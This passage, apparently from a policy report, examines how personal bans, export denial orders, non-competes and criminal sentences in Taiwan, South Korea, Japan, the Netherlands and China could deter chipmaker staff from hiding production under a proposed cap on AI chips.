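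An officer bar of this kind could keep someone off TSMC's board, because TSMC's shares trade in New York. It wouldn't affect a job at the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, which left the New York Stock Exchange in 2019. It also wouldn't stop a yield engineer from doing that job, since the British and American bans apply to people who run companies. A production-cap law would have to name the work it forbids, such as any job with control over wafer records.

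**Export denial orders.** The US Commerce Department can issue an order that cuts a named person off from American-controlled goods, software and technology. The person may not buy, use or service them as part of any export transaction, and nobody else may supply them on that person's behalf. After a conviction for smuggling or breaking export-control law, the order can last up to ten years. The department can also issue a temporary order, for 180 days at a time, if it expects a violation soon.

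Nearly every advanced fab uses American machines, so a denial order might come close to a worldwide ban from chipmaking. A fab that gave a banned engineer the software or manuals for an American etching machine would risk its own supply. This is an inference from the wording of the orders, and the Commerce Department has mostly used them against traders and smugglers rather than fab staff.

A ban on an engineer also applies wherever he works, whereas a banned company can move its staff to a new company that isn't banned. Huawei, which the United States had put on a trade blacklist, sold its Honor phone business in 2020 and reportedly moved some research teams there. The United States didn't blacklist Honor, which could then buy American technology again, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

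The best-known denial order punished the Chinese telecoms manufacturer ZTE for protecting its staff. ZTE pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegal shipments to Iran. It told American officials that it had disciplined 35 employees involved, when it had paid them full bonuses. In April 2018 the Commerce Department denied ZTE's export privileges for seven years, and within a month the company had stopped its main operations. The department lifted the order that July, after ZTE had paid a $1 billion penalty, put $400 million in escrow and agreed to replace its board and senior managers. The threat to ZTE's supplies forced out its leaders faster than a trial could have.

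| Ban | Longest term | What the person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| UK competition disqualification | 15 years | Work as an engineer, or manage a company abroad |
| SEC officer and director bar | Life | Run a private company, or work below officer level |
| US export denial order after a conviction | 10 years | Work that needs no American-controlled items |

### The case for barring price fixers

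In *Antitrust Sanctions* (2012), Douglas Ginsburg, a federal appeals judge, and Joshua Wright, a law professor, made the best-known argument for bans. In a large public company, they argue, shareholders bear the fine but don't run the business and can only hold or sell their shares. Officers and directors could prevent price fixing, but they gain from it as long as it raises profits. They would therefore stop raising company fines and punish individuals more. People who fixed prices would face prison, a personal fine and a ban, while directors who carelessly failed to stop them would face a fine and a ban.

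They see a ban as a cheap substitute for part of a prison term. Keeping someone in an American federal prison cost about $27,000 a year when they wrote, while they call a ban "effectively costless to society". They also doubt that a prison sentence adds much damage to a reputation after about the first year, so a short sentence followed by a ban could deter as well as a long one. They cite the Office of Fair Trading's 2007 survey, in which British respondents ranked disqualification second only to criminal penalties as a reason to comply.

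A ban has an economic cost when the banned person has rare skills. Becker counted a prisoner's wasted time as a cost of prison, and a process engineer who has to sell insurance for ten years is also wasting time. Investors seem to think a single chip engineer can matter a great deal. SMIC's shares fell almost 10 percent in December 2020 on reports that its co-chief executive, Liang Mong-song, had resigned (Fortune, *Shares of China’s chief chipmaker plunge after co-CEO departs without warning*, 2020).

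In a reply to Ginsburg and Wright's article, Klawiter (2010) questioned how much their proposal would change, arguing that American prosecutors were already concentrating on executives and moving towards what they wanted. In *Director Accountability for Breach of Competition Law*, the law lecturer Chijioke-Oforji points to practical difficulties in getting the full deterrent effect from British bans. Apart from surveys, Ginsburg and Wright had little evidence that bans deter anyone, since no country had used them much against cartels.

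Their plea-bargain proposal, which would let some defendants accept a ban in place of prison, would need care in a fab. The ban would be just short enough that the average defendant prefers it. For the vice-president who would lose $2 million a year, a ban of about seven years is roughly as bad as a prison term valued at $10 million. No ban is equivalent to prison for the administrator, because two years in prison is as bad as losing $4 million and a lifetime ban costs at most $1.2 million. If prosecutors offered bans to everyone, junior staff would receive a much lighter punishment than prison, which may be acceptable if they testify in return.

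Ginsburg and Wright also note that a ban hurts people more when their skills are useful in only one industry. That is the strongest reason to expect bans to work better in chipmaking than in most industries. Two episodes in the chip industry give some idea of whether people and companies would comply.

### Americans in Chinese fabs

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department published a rule restricting who could help make advanced chips in China. From 12 October, US citizens, permanent residents and anyone else in the United States needed a licence to support that production, even if no American equipment was involved. For logic chips, "advanced" meant roughly the 16-nanometre generation or better, and the rule set similar thresholds for memory. Ordinary office work didn't count as support.

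Companies reacted within days. The American toolmakers Lam Research, KLA and Applied Materials pulled staff out of the Chinese memory maker YMTC. The Dutch toolmaker ASML told its American employees on 12 October to stop serving customers in China while it studied the rule. Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, reportedly told its American engineers to stop development work immediately. The Financial Times reported that YMTC had asked American staff in core technical posts to leave.

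The rule affected many senior people. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens in senior posts at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. They could apply for a licence, move to work the rule didn't cover, leave the company, or give up their citizenship. Nobody seems to have published a full count of what they chose.

The clearest case of an executive changing citizenship is Gerald Yin, who founded the Chinese toolmaker AMEC after a long career in Silicon Valley. Earlier company reports listed Yin as American, but the annual report published in April 2025 listed him as Chinese. China doesn't recognise dual nationality, so regaining Chinese citizenship means giving up American citizenship. Yin led the company throughout.

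This compliance was impressive for a rule that took effect in five days, but a production cap would be a harder test. Nobody had accused these people of anything, and knowingly breaking the rule could mean twenty years in prison. Most of the people who quickly stopped were employed by companies that depended on American goodwill and could give them other duties at the same pay. In terms of the earlier example, the ban cost them close to nothing a year, but it would cost an engineer more if every advanced fab had to turn them away.

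People with more at stake in China could stay there by giving up the legal status that made the rule apply to them, whereas a ban on a named person would still apply after a change of passport. The rule also didn't stop Chinese progress. In 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC under Liang, who is Taiwanese and not an American citizen, so the rule didn't cover him.

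In October 2023 the Commerce Department exempted Americans from part of the rule if they work for companies based in the United States or many allied countries. That made sense because those companies already had to obey their own governments' controls, and a ban on individuals needs less policing when their employers are regulated too.

### The engineer TSMC couldn't keep from Samsung

Liang spent 17 years at TSMC, where he worked on the transistors that later became standard in advanced chips. The company paid him NT$626.9 million (about $20 million) over that time. In 2006 it passed him over for one of two top research posts and moved him to a programme for older technology. *The Liang Mong-song Story* (Chen, 2015) reconstructs what happened next from the confidential verdicts.

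When Liang left TSMC in 2009, he agreed not to join a competitor for two years. The company held back half of his bonus shares, worth more than NT$100 million (about $3 million), which he would lose if he broke the agreement. He told TSMC he would teach at a Taiwanese university. Six months later he was a visiting professor at Sungkyunkwan University, a Samsung-backed university in South Korea.

TSMC warned Liang in 2010 that he would lose the shares if he worked for Samsung. He denied working there and promised not to join the company, and TSMC paid out the shares in instalments. In July 2011, five months after the agreement expired and two months after the last payment, he became chief technology officer of Samsung's logic-chip division.

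TSMC sued later that year. It asked a Taiwanese court to stop Liang from revealing trade secrets, from giving Samsung information about TSMC's research staff, and from working for Samsung. TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015) explains that the court granted the first two requests but refused the third because the two years were over. The court also gave weight to the argument that TSMC had interfered with his right to work.

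On appeal, TSMC produced better evidence about Liang's teaching post. A Korean law firm found that he had been teaching at Samsung's corporate university, inside its factory complex, and that his ten students were experienced Samsung employees. Travel records showed that he was in South Korea for 340 of 630 days, although he taught one three-hour course a week. In May 2014 the appeal court barred him from working for Samsung in any capacity until the end of 2015, and the Supreme Court upheld that ruling in August 2015. No Taiwanese court had previously barred an executive from working for a competitor after a non-compete agreement expired.

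The ban came too late to help TSMC much. Experts hired by TSMC had found that successive generations of Samsung's chips looked more and more like TSMC's. Samsung began mass production with the new transistors in December 2014, at least six months ahead of TSMC. According to Chen, Liang was still working at Samsung's research headquarters in Seoul in January 2015, eight months after the appeal court's order. By the time the Supreme Court ruled, the ban had about four months left.

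Liang left Samsung in 2015 after the ruling, according to Asia Business Daily's *TSMC's Traitor, From Samsung's Mercenary to China's Semiconductor Hero*. TSMC had tried to keep him from its South Korean competitor, but the ban covered only that employer and helped to free him to work for other fabs. In October 2017, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC appointed him co-chief executive (SMIC, 2017). He still held the post in 2026, when the company granted him more than 80,000 share units, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網's *梁孟松低調神隱4年？* (2026).

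The withheld shares may have influenced Liang more than the courts did. He didn't formally join Samsung until he had collected the last of them, although the evidence about his teaching suggests he was already useful to Samsung by then. A production-cap law could copy the idea by having an independent body hold part of each senior fab officer's pay for several years and keep the money if the officer hid output. Unlike a ban, this would deter an officer who was about to retire or had an offer from abroad. The body would need to check compliance itself, since TSMC largely took Liang's word that he had complied.

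In November 2025 TSMC sued another former executive, senior vice-president Lo Wei-jen, over a non-compete agreement after he joined Intel (Bloomberg Law, *TSMC Sues Ex-Executive Over Move to Join Intel*, 2025). In 2006 Lo had received one of the two promotions that Liang wanted.

### Who would enforce a ban abroad?

A British disqualification bars a person from managing British companies, and an SEC bar covers companies registered with the SEC. No general treaty makes one country honour another's professional bans, so each government that joined a production cap would need a law recognising the others' bans. The inspectors could keep a list of banned people and compare it with each fab's staff records, which seems easier than counting chips.

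Ginsburg and Wright suggest plea bargains that could bar a price fixer from working for any company in the industry that is located in the United States or sells there. One country's ban could then reach companies abroad, since few advanced chipmakers could give up the American market to keep one engineer. An agreement could apply even more pressure by forbidding ASML to service any fab that knowingly employed someone on the list. This would only work against fabs that want to obey the agreement or need machines from its members.

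A country outside the agreement would have good reason to hire a banned engineer. If the administrator sees an even chance of finding an equally well-paid job in such a country, the expected cost of a ten-year ban falls from $133,000 to about $66,000. Many people would refuse to move their families for such a job, but Liang's career suggests that the most capable would have offers.

Much depends on whether China joins. If it did, along with the United States, Taiwan and South Korea, very few advanced fabs would remain outside. A banned engineer couldn't make AI chips in a country that had no fab and no way to buy the machines for one. If China stayed out, SMIC would be an obvious employer, and a ban would mostly move skilled people to fabs that inspectors can't visit.

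That risk is greatest for the few people who know how to build a new process. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, Russia, Japan and the European Union feared that unemployed weapons scientists would work for hostile states, so they set up a centre in Moscow that paid the scientists to do civilian research. Governments could likewise let a banned process expert keep working on ordinary chips, under supervision, and forbid only work on AI chips. This narrower ban would be a lighter penalty and so deter less, but it would also give the expert less reason to leave.

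### How long could a ban last?

Private agreements between companies and staff could impose only short bans, because Taiwan and China both limit non-compete clauses to two years. Both also expect the employer to pay for them. Chinese guidelines from 2025 let employees stop complying if that pay is more than a month late after a reminder, or three months late without one, according to DLA Piper (2025). A two-year ban would be a weak penalty for hiding 300,000 chips. At the same discount rate, it would cost the administrator about $208,000, or $37,000 in expectation.

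A ban that punishes an offence can last longer because it does more than protect an employer's interests. The US Supreme Court has rejected several constitutional challenges to occupational bans, including claims that they punish a person twice. However, automatic bans may be struck down. Ginsburg and Wright record that Hungary's two-year ban for executives of companies that joined cartels was ruled unconstitutional.

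Taiwan's constitution protects the right to work, and its Constitutional Court has ruled on when a conviction can bar someone from driving a taxi. In 2004 it upheld a lifetime ban for people convicted of crimes such as murder and robbery, because passengers are vulnerable. In 2017 it struck down a rule that took licences away for a wider range of offences, some of which showed no real danger to passengers. Banning someone who had falsified wafer records from handling them would meet the court's demand for a link between the offence and the job, but a ban on all work in the chip industry would be harder to defend.

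Governments would lose only part of the deterrent if they set bans well short of a lifetime. A ten-year ban costs the administrator 61 percent as much as a lifetime ban, and a fifteen-year ban costs 76 percent as much.

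## Would courts in chip-making countries imprison their own industry's staff?

A few countries employ most of the people who could order or hide undeclared chip production. TSMC is Taiwanese, Samsung and SK Hynix are South Korean, Japan and the Netherlands supply much of the machinery, and China is building its own industry. A prison term in a production-cap law would deter these people only if their local courts were willing to impose it.

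Courts in all five countries have imprisoned people for industrial crimes. But they may be more lenient toward people who break the law to enrich a leading national company than toward people who harm one, and undeclared production would enrich the company.

### Ten years for photographing TSMC's screens

Chen Li-ming was a yield engineer at TSMC before he moved to the marketing department of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese unit, which sells chipmaking machines to TSMC. From August 2023 he repeatedly got former colleagues to open confidential files on their work laptops so that he could photograph the screens, according to 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026). Another TSMC engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, had no access to the database, so he borrowed an unwitting colleague's login. Prosecutors said the purpose was to improve Tokyo Electron's etching machines so that TSMC would use them to mass-produce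 its 2-nanometre chips, according to 謝's *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞* (2026).

Taiwan rewrote its National Security Act in 2022 to deal with leaks of key technology. The act sets a prison term of five to twelve years for stealing the trade secrets of a "national core key technology" for a foreign state or a body it controls (全國法規資料庫, *國家安全法*, 2022). Taking such secrets to use them abroad carries three to ten years. The rules took effect only after the government listed 22 such technologies in December 2023, according to the Taipei Times (2023). Methods for making chips below 14 nanometres are on the list.

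In April 2026 the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years for five offences and Chen Wei-chieh to six years. Two other engineers, Wu Ping-chun and Ko Yi-ping, got three and two years respectively. Bruyas (2026) explains in *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan* that Wu and Ko had confessed and obtained TSMC's written forgiveness, while Chen Wei-chieh admitted only the bare facts and was not forgiven. The Supreme Court dismissed both Chens' appeals on 30 July 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*. That was less than thirteen months after TSMC complained to prosecutors, whereas the first Braunschweig verdicts came almost ten years after the Volkswagen scandal broke.

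The known harm was fairly small for sentences of this length. TSMC told the court that Tokyo Electron was a supplier, not a competitor, and that the secrets had gone no further than its Japanese parent. The court was punishing the risk of their spreading. That reasoning would also apply to violations of a production cap, because an extra AI chip is dangerous for what somebody might later do with it.

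However, the case moved quickly because TSMC wanted it to. The company detected the unusual file access through its own monitoring and filed the complaint. A fab that was hiding wafers would have similar logs but every reason to keep them from prosecutors. Courts should also give no weight to such a fab's forgiveness of its staff, since the employer would be the offender.

The act's treatment of informers would be worth copying. An offender who surrenders and thereby exposes an accomplice escapes punishment. One who confesses after being caught, and then exposes an accomplice, may receive a reduced sentence or none. Chen Li-ming got some credit for naming Chen Wei-chieh. Under a similar rule, an engineer involved in a secret run would do best to report it before inspectors found it.

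### What happened to Tokyo Electron

The act also fines an employer for offences that its staff commit in the course of their work, unless the company's representative did everything possible to prevent them. Prosecutors charged Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese unit with failing to supervise Chen Li-ming. The court fined the unit NT$150 million ($4.8 million) but suspended the fine for three years, on condition that it pay NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury. The unit had reported evidence to investigators and settled with TSMC. It accepted the ruling, according to *Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit says it will not appeal ruling* (Lee, 2026).

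The Japanese parent made a profit of about $3.6 billion in the year to March 2025, so the payment came to roughly half a day's earnings. The person in the earlier examples, who would pay $2 million to avoid each year in prison, would pay up to $20 million to avoid Chen Li-ming's ten years. The case clearly illustrates some economists' worry that companies escape while employees suffer.

Lu Yi-yin, who worked for Tokyo Electron's unit, received the lightest sentence, though her conduct came closest to falsifying a fab's records. She deleted the photographs that Chen Li-ming had taken, but later found that the files had reappeared and told the company, which told investigators. The court gave her ten months, suspended for three years, and ordered her to pay NT$1 million. At the end of July her appeal was still before the Supreme Court.

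More Taiwanese cases are likely. In July 2026 prosecutors indicted a former TSMC deputy manager for allegedly copying 21 confidential documents (James, 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*). According to DIGITIMES, 169 judicial panels handle national-security and military cases. Taiwan has judges who can deal with this kind of crime and are willing to send engineers to prison for it.

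### When the secrets belonged to an American company

In an earlier Taiwanese case, a local company received trade secrets rather than losing them. United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a large contract chipmaker, agreed to develop memory chips for the Chinese company Fujian Jinhua, although it had no memory business. It hired two engineers, Ho Chien-ting and Wang Yung-ming, from Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary, and they brought Micron's secrets with them.

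UMC's computer department found Micron files on Ho's computer. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a senior vice-president then approved two laptops cut off from the company network so that staff could use the files without the department noticing. A vice-president who wanted to hide wafers might get around a fab's tracking software in much the same way. Taiwanese prosecutors charged three employees, but not the senior vice-president.

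In June 2020 a court in Taichung sentenced Ho to five and a half years in prison, Wang to four and a half and their manager, Rong Le-tien, to six and a half. It also fined UMC NT$100 million ($3.4 million), as the Taipei Times (2020) reported. At least the trial court, then, was willing to impose heavy sentences for enriching a Taiwanese company.

UMC and Micron settled their worldwide dispute in November 2021, according to the Taipei Times (2021). Two months later, on appeal, the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court acquitted Rong, cut Ho's prison term to one year and Wang's to six months, and suspended both terms. It also reduced UMC's fine to NT$20 million and suspended it. TIPLO's *UMC handed TWD20 million for trade secrets theft lawsuit launched by Micron* (2022) summarises the court's reasons: Ho and Wang had pleaded guilty and had never been in prison, Micron didn't object to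 leniency, and UMC had tried to make amends. In the United States, UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 and paid $60 million, more than eighty times the suspended Taiwanese fine.

By November 2024, the court that issued the appeal ruling was retrying the case, with Rong and UMC again among the defendants (智慧財產及商業法院, *刑事裁定 113年度刑智聲字第33號*, 2024).

Prosecutors had previously accused UMC's former chairman, Robert Tsao, and vice-chairman, John Hsuan, of illegally funding He Jian, a Chinese chipmaker. The High Court acquitted both for lack of evidence (Semiconductor Digest, *Reports*, 2009), and did so again after a retrial (Shen, *Former UMC execs found not guilty in Hejian case retrial*). The two men then complained to Taiwan's government watchdog, the 監察院, whose *調查報告* records their argument that He Jian had been a business judgement and that the prosecution had ruined the company's plans. A fab's leaders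 could make the same argument about undeclared output, and prosecutors who lost such a case might have to justify bringing it.

Two smaller Taiwanese cases fit the pattern less well. An engineer who copied memory-chip secrets from Nanya, a Taiwanese company, for a job interview was sentenced to 22 months in prison, according to TIPLO's *Former Nanya engineer sentenced to 22 months in prison* (2024). An employee of the chip-testing company Integrated Service Technology who used someone else's trade secrets in his work there was sentenced to one year, which the court didn't suspend, and his employer had to pay NT$5 million, according to 臺灣新竹地方法院's *刑事判決 110年度智訴字第1號*. So Taiwanese judges sometimes imprison people who break the law on behalf of a local chip company.

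### South Korea's engineers and chairmen

In August 2026 the Seoul High Court upheld an 18-month sentence for a former SK Hynix employee. He had printed or photographed documents about image sensors while working at the company's office in China, and in 2022 he put some of the information in a résumé, according to The Express Tribune's *Former SK Hynix employee jailed for leaking information to a Chinese firm* (2026). The employers he hoped to join included Huawei's chip unit (Wang, *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets*, 2026). He received a prison sentence even though he admitted everything and SK Hynix recovered most of the documents.

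Other prison terms have been longer. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years for passing memory-chip technology to CXMT, a Chinese competitor.

South Korean courts used to be more lenient. The Federation of Korean Industries, a business lobby, looked at 33 first-instance cases under the country's industrial-technology law in 2021 and found that 88 percent had ended in an acquittal or a suspended sentence. Only two led to prison. After years of complaints from chipmakers, the national sentencing commission raised its recommended maximum sentence for sending core technology abroad to 18 years, effective July 2024. Judges became tougher once the government and the industry had both decided that leaks were a national problem.

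The heads of South Korea's business groups, by contrast, have often avoided prison. Lawyers joke about a "three-five rule", meaning a three-year sentence suspended for five years. Lee Kun-hee, the chairman of Samsung, received this sentence for tax evasion and breach of trust, and the president pardoned him in December 2009 so that he could help the country's bid for the Winter Olympics. Chung Mong-koo of Hyundai was sentenced to three years for embezzlement in 2007. An appeal judge suspended the sentence because he was unwilling to put the national economy at risk, and Chung was pardoned in 2008.

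Jay Y. Lee, Lee Kun-hee's son and successor, did go to prison. A court sentenced him to five years in August 2017 for bribing a confidante of South Korea's president. An appeal court suspended the sentence after he had spent almost a year in custody. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial, and in January 2021 he went back to prison for a term of two and a half years. The government paroled him that August and pardoned him a year later, saying the country needed him to help overcome an economic crisis. He spent about 18 months in custody altogether, the same length as the sentence the SK Hynix employee received for what he put in his résumé.

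Lee's conviction also carried a five-year employment ban. He kept running Samsung without pay, and the justice minister decided that unpaid work didn't count as employment. The pardon then removed the ban. A production-cap law that barred people from the chip industry would need to cover unpaid work too.

These cases are weak evidence of how courts treat loyal employees. Lee took the bribe money from Samsung and was trying to secure his own control of it, so Samsung was partly a victim. His importance to the company protected him, and that would protect a fab's most senior executives better than its software administrators. The chip industry also has an exception in Chey Tae-won, the chairman of the group that owns SK Hynix, who served more than two and a half years for embezzlement before his pardon in 2015.

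### A law aimed at chief executives

South Korea has also tried to hold senior managers responsible for what happens in their factories. The Serious Accidents Punishment Act took effect on 27 January 2022 for workplaces with at least 50 workers, and two years later for those with five to 49. It applies when an accident kills someone, when one accident injures two or more people badly enough to need six months of treatment, or when the same hazard makes three people ill within a year.

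Prosecutors can charge whoever has overall authority over the business, or an equivalent person in charge of safety. That person has to:

- set up a working safety system, with staff and a budget
- act to prevent a repeat after an accident
- carry out any corrections that the authorities order
- check that the company is meeting its duties under other safety laws

A decree adds more detailed duties. For example, managers must look for hazards and ask workers for their views at least every six months, and must have criteria for choosing safe contractors. An executive who neglects these duties and so causes a death faces at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won (about $700,000). The company can be fined up to 5 billion won, and victims can claim up to five times their losses.

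Under some workplace-safety laws, if a worker dies because a guard rail was missing, prosecutors don't have to prove that the chief executive knew about it, only that the executive neglected a duty and that the neglect led to the death. An offence of failing to prevent undeclared production could work in much the same way. A cap law could list the checks a fab's chief executive must arrange, such as comparing declared yields with defect counts.

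The first prison sentence under the act, in April 2023, was 18 months, suspended for three years. Later that month, the head of Korea Steel became the first executive to go to prison under it, for one year. By mid-2025, according to the research service of the National Assembly, courts had convicted defendants in 49 cases and suspended the prison term in 42, or 86 percent, compared with a usual rate of about 37 percent in South Korean criminal cases. The average term was 13 months. Nearly three-quarters of all cases were still under investigation.

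The main exception came in September 2025, when a trial court sentenced the head of the battery maker Aricell to 15 years in prison over a fire that killed 23 people. Aricell had been rushing to meet a military order, and its staff had swapped samples to get past government inspectors. A fab could deceive inspectors in much the same way with scrapped chips. But the court imposed such a long sentence because of the deaths, and making extra chips doesn't kill anyone.

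The act took effect in stages, which allows a rough test of whether it saved lives. For two years the threat of prison applied to large workplaces but not small ones. Deaths at work are hard to hide, and the labour ministry counts those in the accidents it investigates.

| Year | 50 or more workers (covered from 2022) | Under 50 workers (exempt until 2024) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 248 | 435 | 683 |
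| 2022 | 256 | 388 | 644 |
| 2023 | 244 | 354 | 598 |
| 2024 | 250 | 339 | 589 |

Total deaths fell by 14 percent in three years. In 2022 and 2023, the improvement was at workplaces exempt from the new penalty, which averaged 371 deaths a year, 15 percent fewer than before the act. The large workplaces, which the act covered, averaged 250, slightly more than before. In the first nine months of 2025, when the act covered both groups, total deaths rose to 457 from 443 in the same months of 2024.

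This is discouraging evidence about personal liability, but it has weaknesses. A slump in construction may have reduced deaths on small building sites, the government was also giving small companies money and advice on safety, and small companies may have started preparing before the act applied to them. Courts also sentenced executives years after the accident and mostly suspended the sentences, so the evidence is of little use for judging the effect of a threat that people believe.

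A person can avoid undeclared production by refusing to take part, but even a careful chief executive may have a worker die in an accident. The threat of prison should therefore work better against undeclared chip production than against deaths on building sites. Companies may still react as they did in South Korea, where many large firms appointed a chief safety officer after the act passed, partly in the hope that this person would take the blame.

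### Japan suspends its cartel sentences

Japanese law allows up to five years in prison for taking part in a cartel, but in practice courts suspend the terms. In 2021 a Tokyo court convicted a manager from each of two construction companies, Taisei and Kajima, of rigging bids for stations on a magnetic-levitation railway. Both managers had denied the charge. The court sentenced each to 18 months in prison, suspended for three years, and fined each company 250 million yen (about $2.3 million).

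Other countries that could imprison price fixers are also reluctant to do so. Britain's cartel offence carries up to five years in prison, but since the marine-hose case its courts have mostly acquitted defendants or suspended their sentences. Australia's maximum is ten years, and the first individuals sentenced there, in 2022, received suspended terms. In Taiwan, companies and managers who join a cartel normally face prison only if they carry on after the regulator has told them to stop. The Netherlands fines the managers responsible and has no prison term for price fixing.

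In at least one case, a Japanese court was willing to imprison a chip engineer. Yoshitaka Sugita worked for SanDisk, which made flash memory with Toshiba at a plant in Yokkaichi. He copied Toshiba's research data and took it to a new job at SK Hynix. In March 2015 a Tokyo court sentenced him to five years in prison and fined him 3 million yen. SK Hynix had already paid Toshiba $278 million to settle.

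Four months after the engineer was sentenced to prison for a crime that damaged Toshiba, the company's chief executive and two of his predecessors resigned because Toshiba had overstated its profits by more than 200 billion yen under their leadership, deceiving its investors. Prosecutors charged none of the three. The two cases involved different offences, and proving what the three leaders knew would have been hard.

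The Kobe Steel case is closer to a false declaration. For years its staff altered inspection data on metal for cars and aircraft. Prosecutors charged the company but no individuals, and it paid a fine of 100 million yen in 2019. If Japanese prosecutors treated a fab the same way, a test engineer who changed the yield figures would not be charged.

Japan has also made the opposite mistake of prosecuting too readily. In March 2020 police arrested three men from Ohkawara Kakohki, a maker of industrial dryers, for exporting machines that could supposedly help to make biological weapons. The charge depended on how to read a technical rule about sterilisation. Two of the men spent about eleven months in custody. The third, an adviser, developed cancer and died after judges had repeatedly refused him bail. Prosecutors dropped the case days before the trial, and a court later ruled the investigation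 unlawful. A rule about which partly faulty AI chips count as working could lead to the same kind of error and put honest yield engineers in custody.

### The Netherlands and the man who wrote to Russia

In July 2025 a court in Rotterdam gave a Russian engineer three years in prison for sending chipmaking files to Russia in breach of sanctions. He had worked for ASML and for NXP, a Dutch chipmaker. Prosecutors had asked for four years.

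Dutch courts can also convict people who break the law for their company. When a company commits a crime, prosecutors may charge anyone who ordered or effectively directed it, including a manager who knew, had the power to step in and did nothing. That would cover the vice-president who ordered the extra wafers and perhaps a plant manager who tolerated them.

Big Dutch companies have usually settled instead. SBM Offshore, which builds floating oil platforms, paid $240 million in 2014 to end a Dutch bribery investigation, and no executive stood trial in the Netherlands. A court in Houston later sentenced its former chief executive, a British citizen, to three years in prison for his part in the bribery. Dutch authorities are less lenient with small companies. In 2023 a Rotterdam court sentenced a trader to 18 months for selling chips and other electronics to Russia through his company. The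 company was Dutch but tiny, and the Dutch government badly wanted the trade to stop.

### China, and output that the state wants

Under Chinese criminal law, when a company commits a crime, the court can fine it and also imprison the managers in charge and the staff directly responsible. Prosecutors need a specific offence to charge, and making too many AI chips isn't one, so China would first have to make it one.

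Chinese courts have punished people in the chip industry for crimes that harmed national champions. Zhao Weiguo, who built the state-backed group Tsinghua Unigroup, received a suspended death sentence, which normally becomes life imprisonment, in May 2025 for corruption that cost the state hundreds of millions of yuan. Two months later a Shanghai court convicted 14 people linked to a start-up that had stolen chip designs from Huawei, with prison terms of up to six years.

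China also has real production caps, though not on chips. It sets yearly quotas for rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets, and illegal mines and smelters exceeded them for years. Since October 2024 officials have been able to confiscate a company's illegal gains and fine it five to ten times as much again. By Becker's reasoning, a company that loses between six and eleven times its gain when caught will be deterred if the chance of detection is at least

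1 ÷ 11 ≈ 9 percent with the highest fine, or 1 ÷ 6 ≈ 17 percent with the lowest

The managers responsible face disciplinary measures unless they have committed a separate crime. China thus punishes breaches of a production quota mainly through financial penalties on the company.

The best evidence that China would jail factory staff for false records comes from steel. In March 2021 inspectors found that four mills in Tangshan, near Beijing, had ignored orders to cut output on smoggy days and faked their records. By early 2022 courts had sentenced 47 people from those mills to between six and 18 months over falsified pollution data. They had broken the law for their employers' benefit in an industry that China values. But the central government wanted clean air, particularly before the Winter Olympics, and the mills had defied it.

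If the Chinese government itself wanted the extra chips, no prosecutor would charge the managers of a state-backed fab for making them, because the Communist Party supervises the country's police, prosecutors and courts. Prosecutors might instead charge an engineer who revealed the production. A government that was secretly exceeding its cap would surely regard the true number of wafers as a state secret, and giving state secrets to a foreign body can bring a life sentence. The MIRI draft's offer of asylum would matter far more to that engineer than any promise of immunity in a Chinese court.

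The problem extends beyond China. A Taiwanese or South Korean government that thought its neighbours were cheating might quietly welcome some extra output. It wouldn't need to order anything, since prosecutors could treat other cases as more urgent. Only a foreign court could then try the accused, if it could get hold of them.

### Do courts protect the national champion?

The table compares some of the cases by who lost and who gained.

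| Case | Who lost | Who gained | Result for individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC leak, Taiwan | TSMC | Japanese supplier | 2 to 10 years in prison |
| Micron secrets, Taiwan | American chipmaker | UMC | 6 and 12 months, suspended, then a retrial |
| Samsung leak, South Korea | Samsung | Chinese competitor | 7 years at first instance |
| Toshiba leak, Japan | Toshiba | South Korean competitor | 5 years in prison |
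| Kobe Steel data, Japan | Customers | Kobe Steel | No charges |
| Railway bids, Japan | Railway company | Taisei, Kajima and others | 18 months, suspended |
| Chips for Russia, Netherlands | Dutch sanctions policy | Small trading company | 18 months in prison |
| Faked records, China | Government clean-air campaign | Steel mills | 6 to 18 months in prison |

Famous cases can be misleading, as the South Korean figures from 2021 show. In the well-known cases, the people who harmed a national champion went to prison and most of those who enriched a large local company didn't, which seems to justify the worry. But a suspended sentence for an obscure leak rarely makes the international news.

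Motive could also explain the difference. People who leak secrets usually want a better job, while people who rig bids are often doing what their employer wants. Judges tend to be more lenient towards people who acted out of loyalty, as Judge Illston was in the display case. The two Taiwanese cases help to separate these explanations. Chen Li-ming and the engineers who brought Micron's files to UMC all wanted to win orders for their new employers. In both cases, engineers confessed and the victim forgave them. Yet Wu and Ko went to prison for helping a foreign supplier at TSMC's expense, while the same court suspended the sentences of Ho and Wang, who had helped UMC at Micron's expense.

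That is about as close to a controlled comparison as real trials are likely to get, and it supports the worry. But the judges applied different laws. Ho and Wang were tried under the ordinary trade-secrets law, and Taiwanese courts can suspend any prison term of two years or less. Sentences under the National Security Act start at three years. Legislators had already decided that TSMC's secrets deserved more protection, so much of the favouritism may lie in the statute.

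The Dutch trader and the Tangshan steelworkers enriched local businesses and still went to prison, because their own governments cared about the rules they had broken. German courts have also convicted managers of the country's largest carmaker, though they suspended several of the sentences. These cases suggest that courts don't reliably protect national champions, and are toughest on conduct that their government sees as a threat to the national interest. Whether they would imprison fab staff for breaking a cap therefore depends on whether the government still supports the cap when the case comes to trial.

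TSMC makes up more than a third of the value of Taiwan's stock market. A Taiwanese judge would know that a long trial of TSMC's leaders might hurt people's savings, and would find the Hyundai judge's argument tempting.

### What a suspended sentence does to the sums

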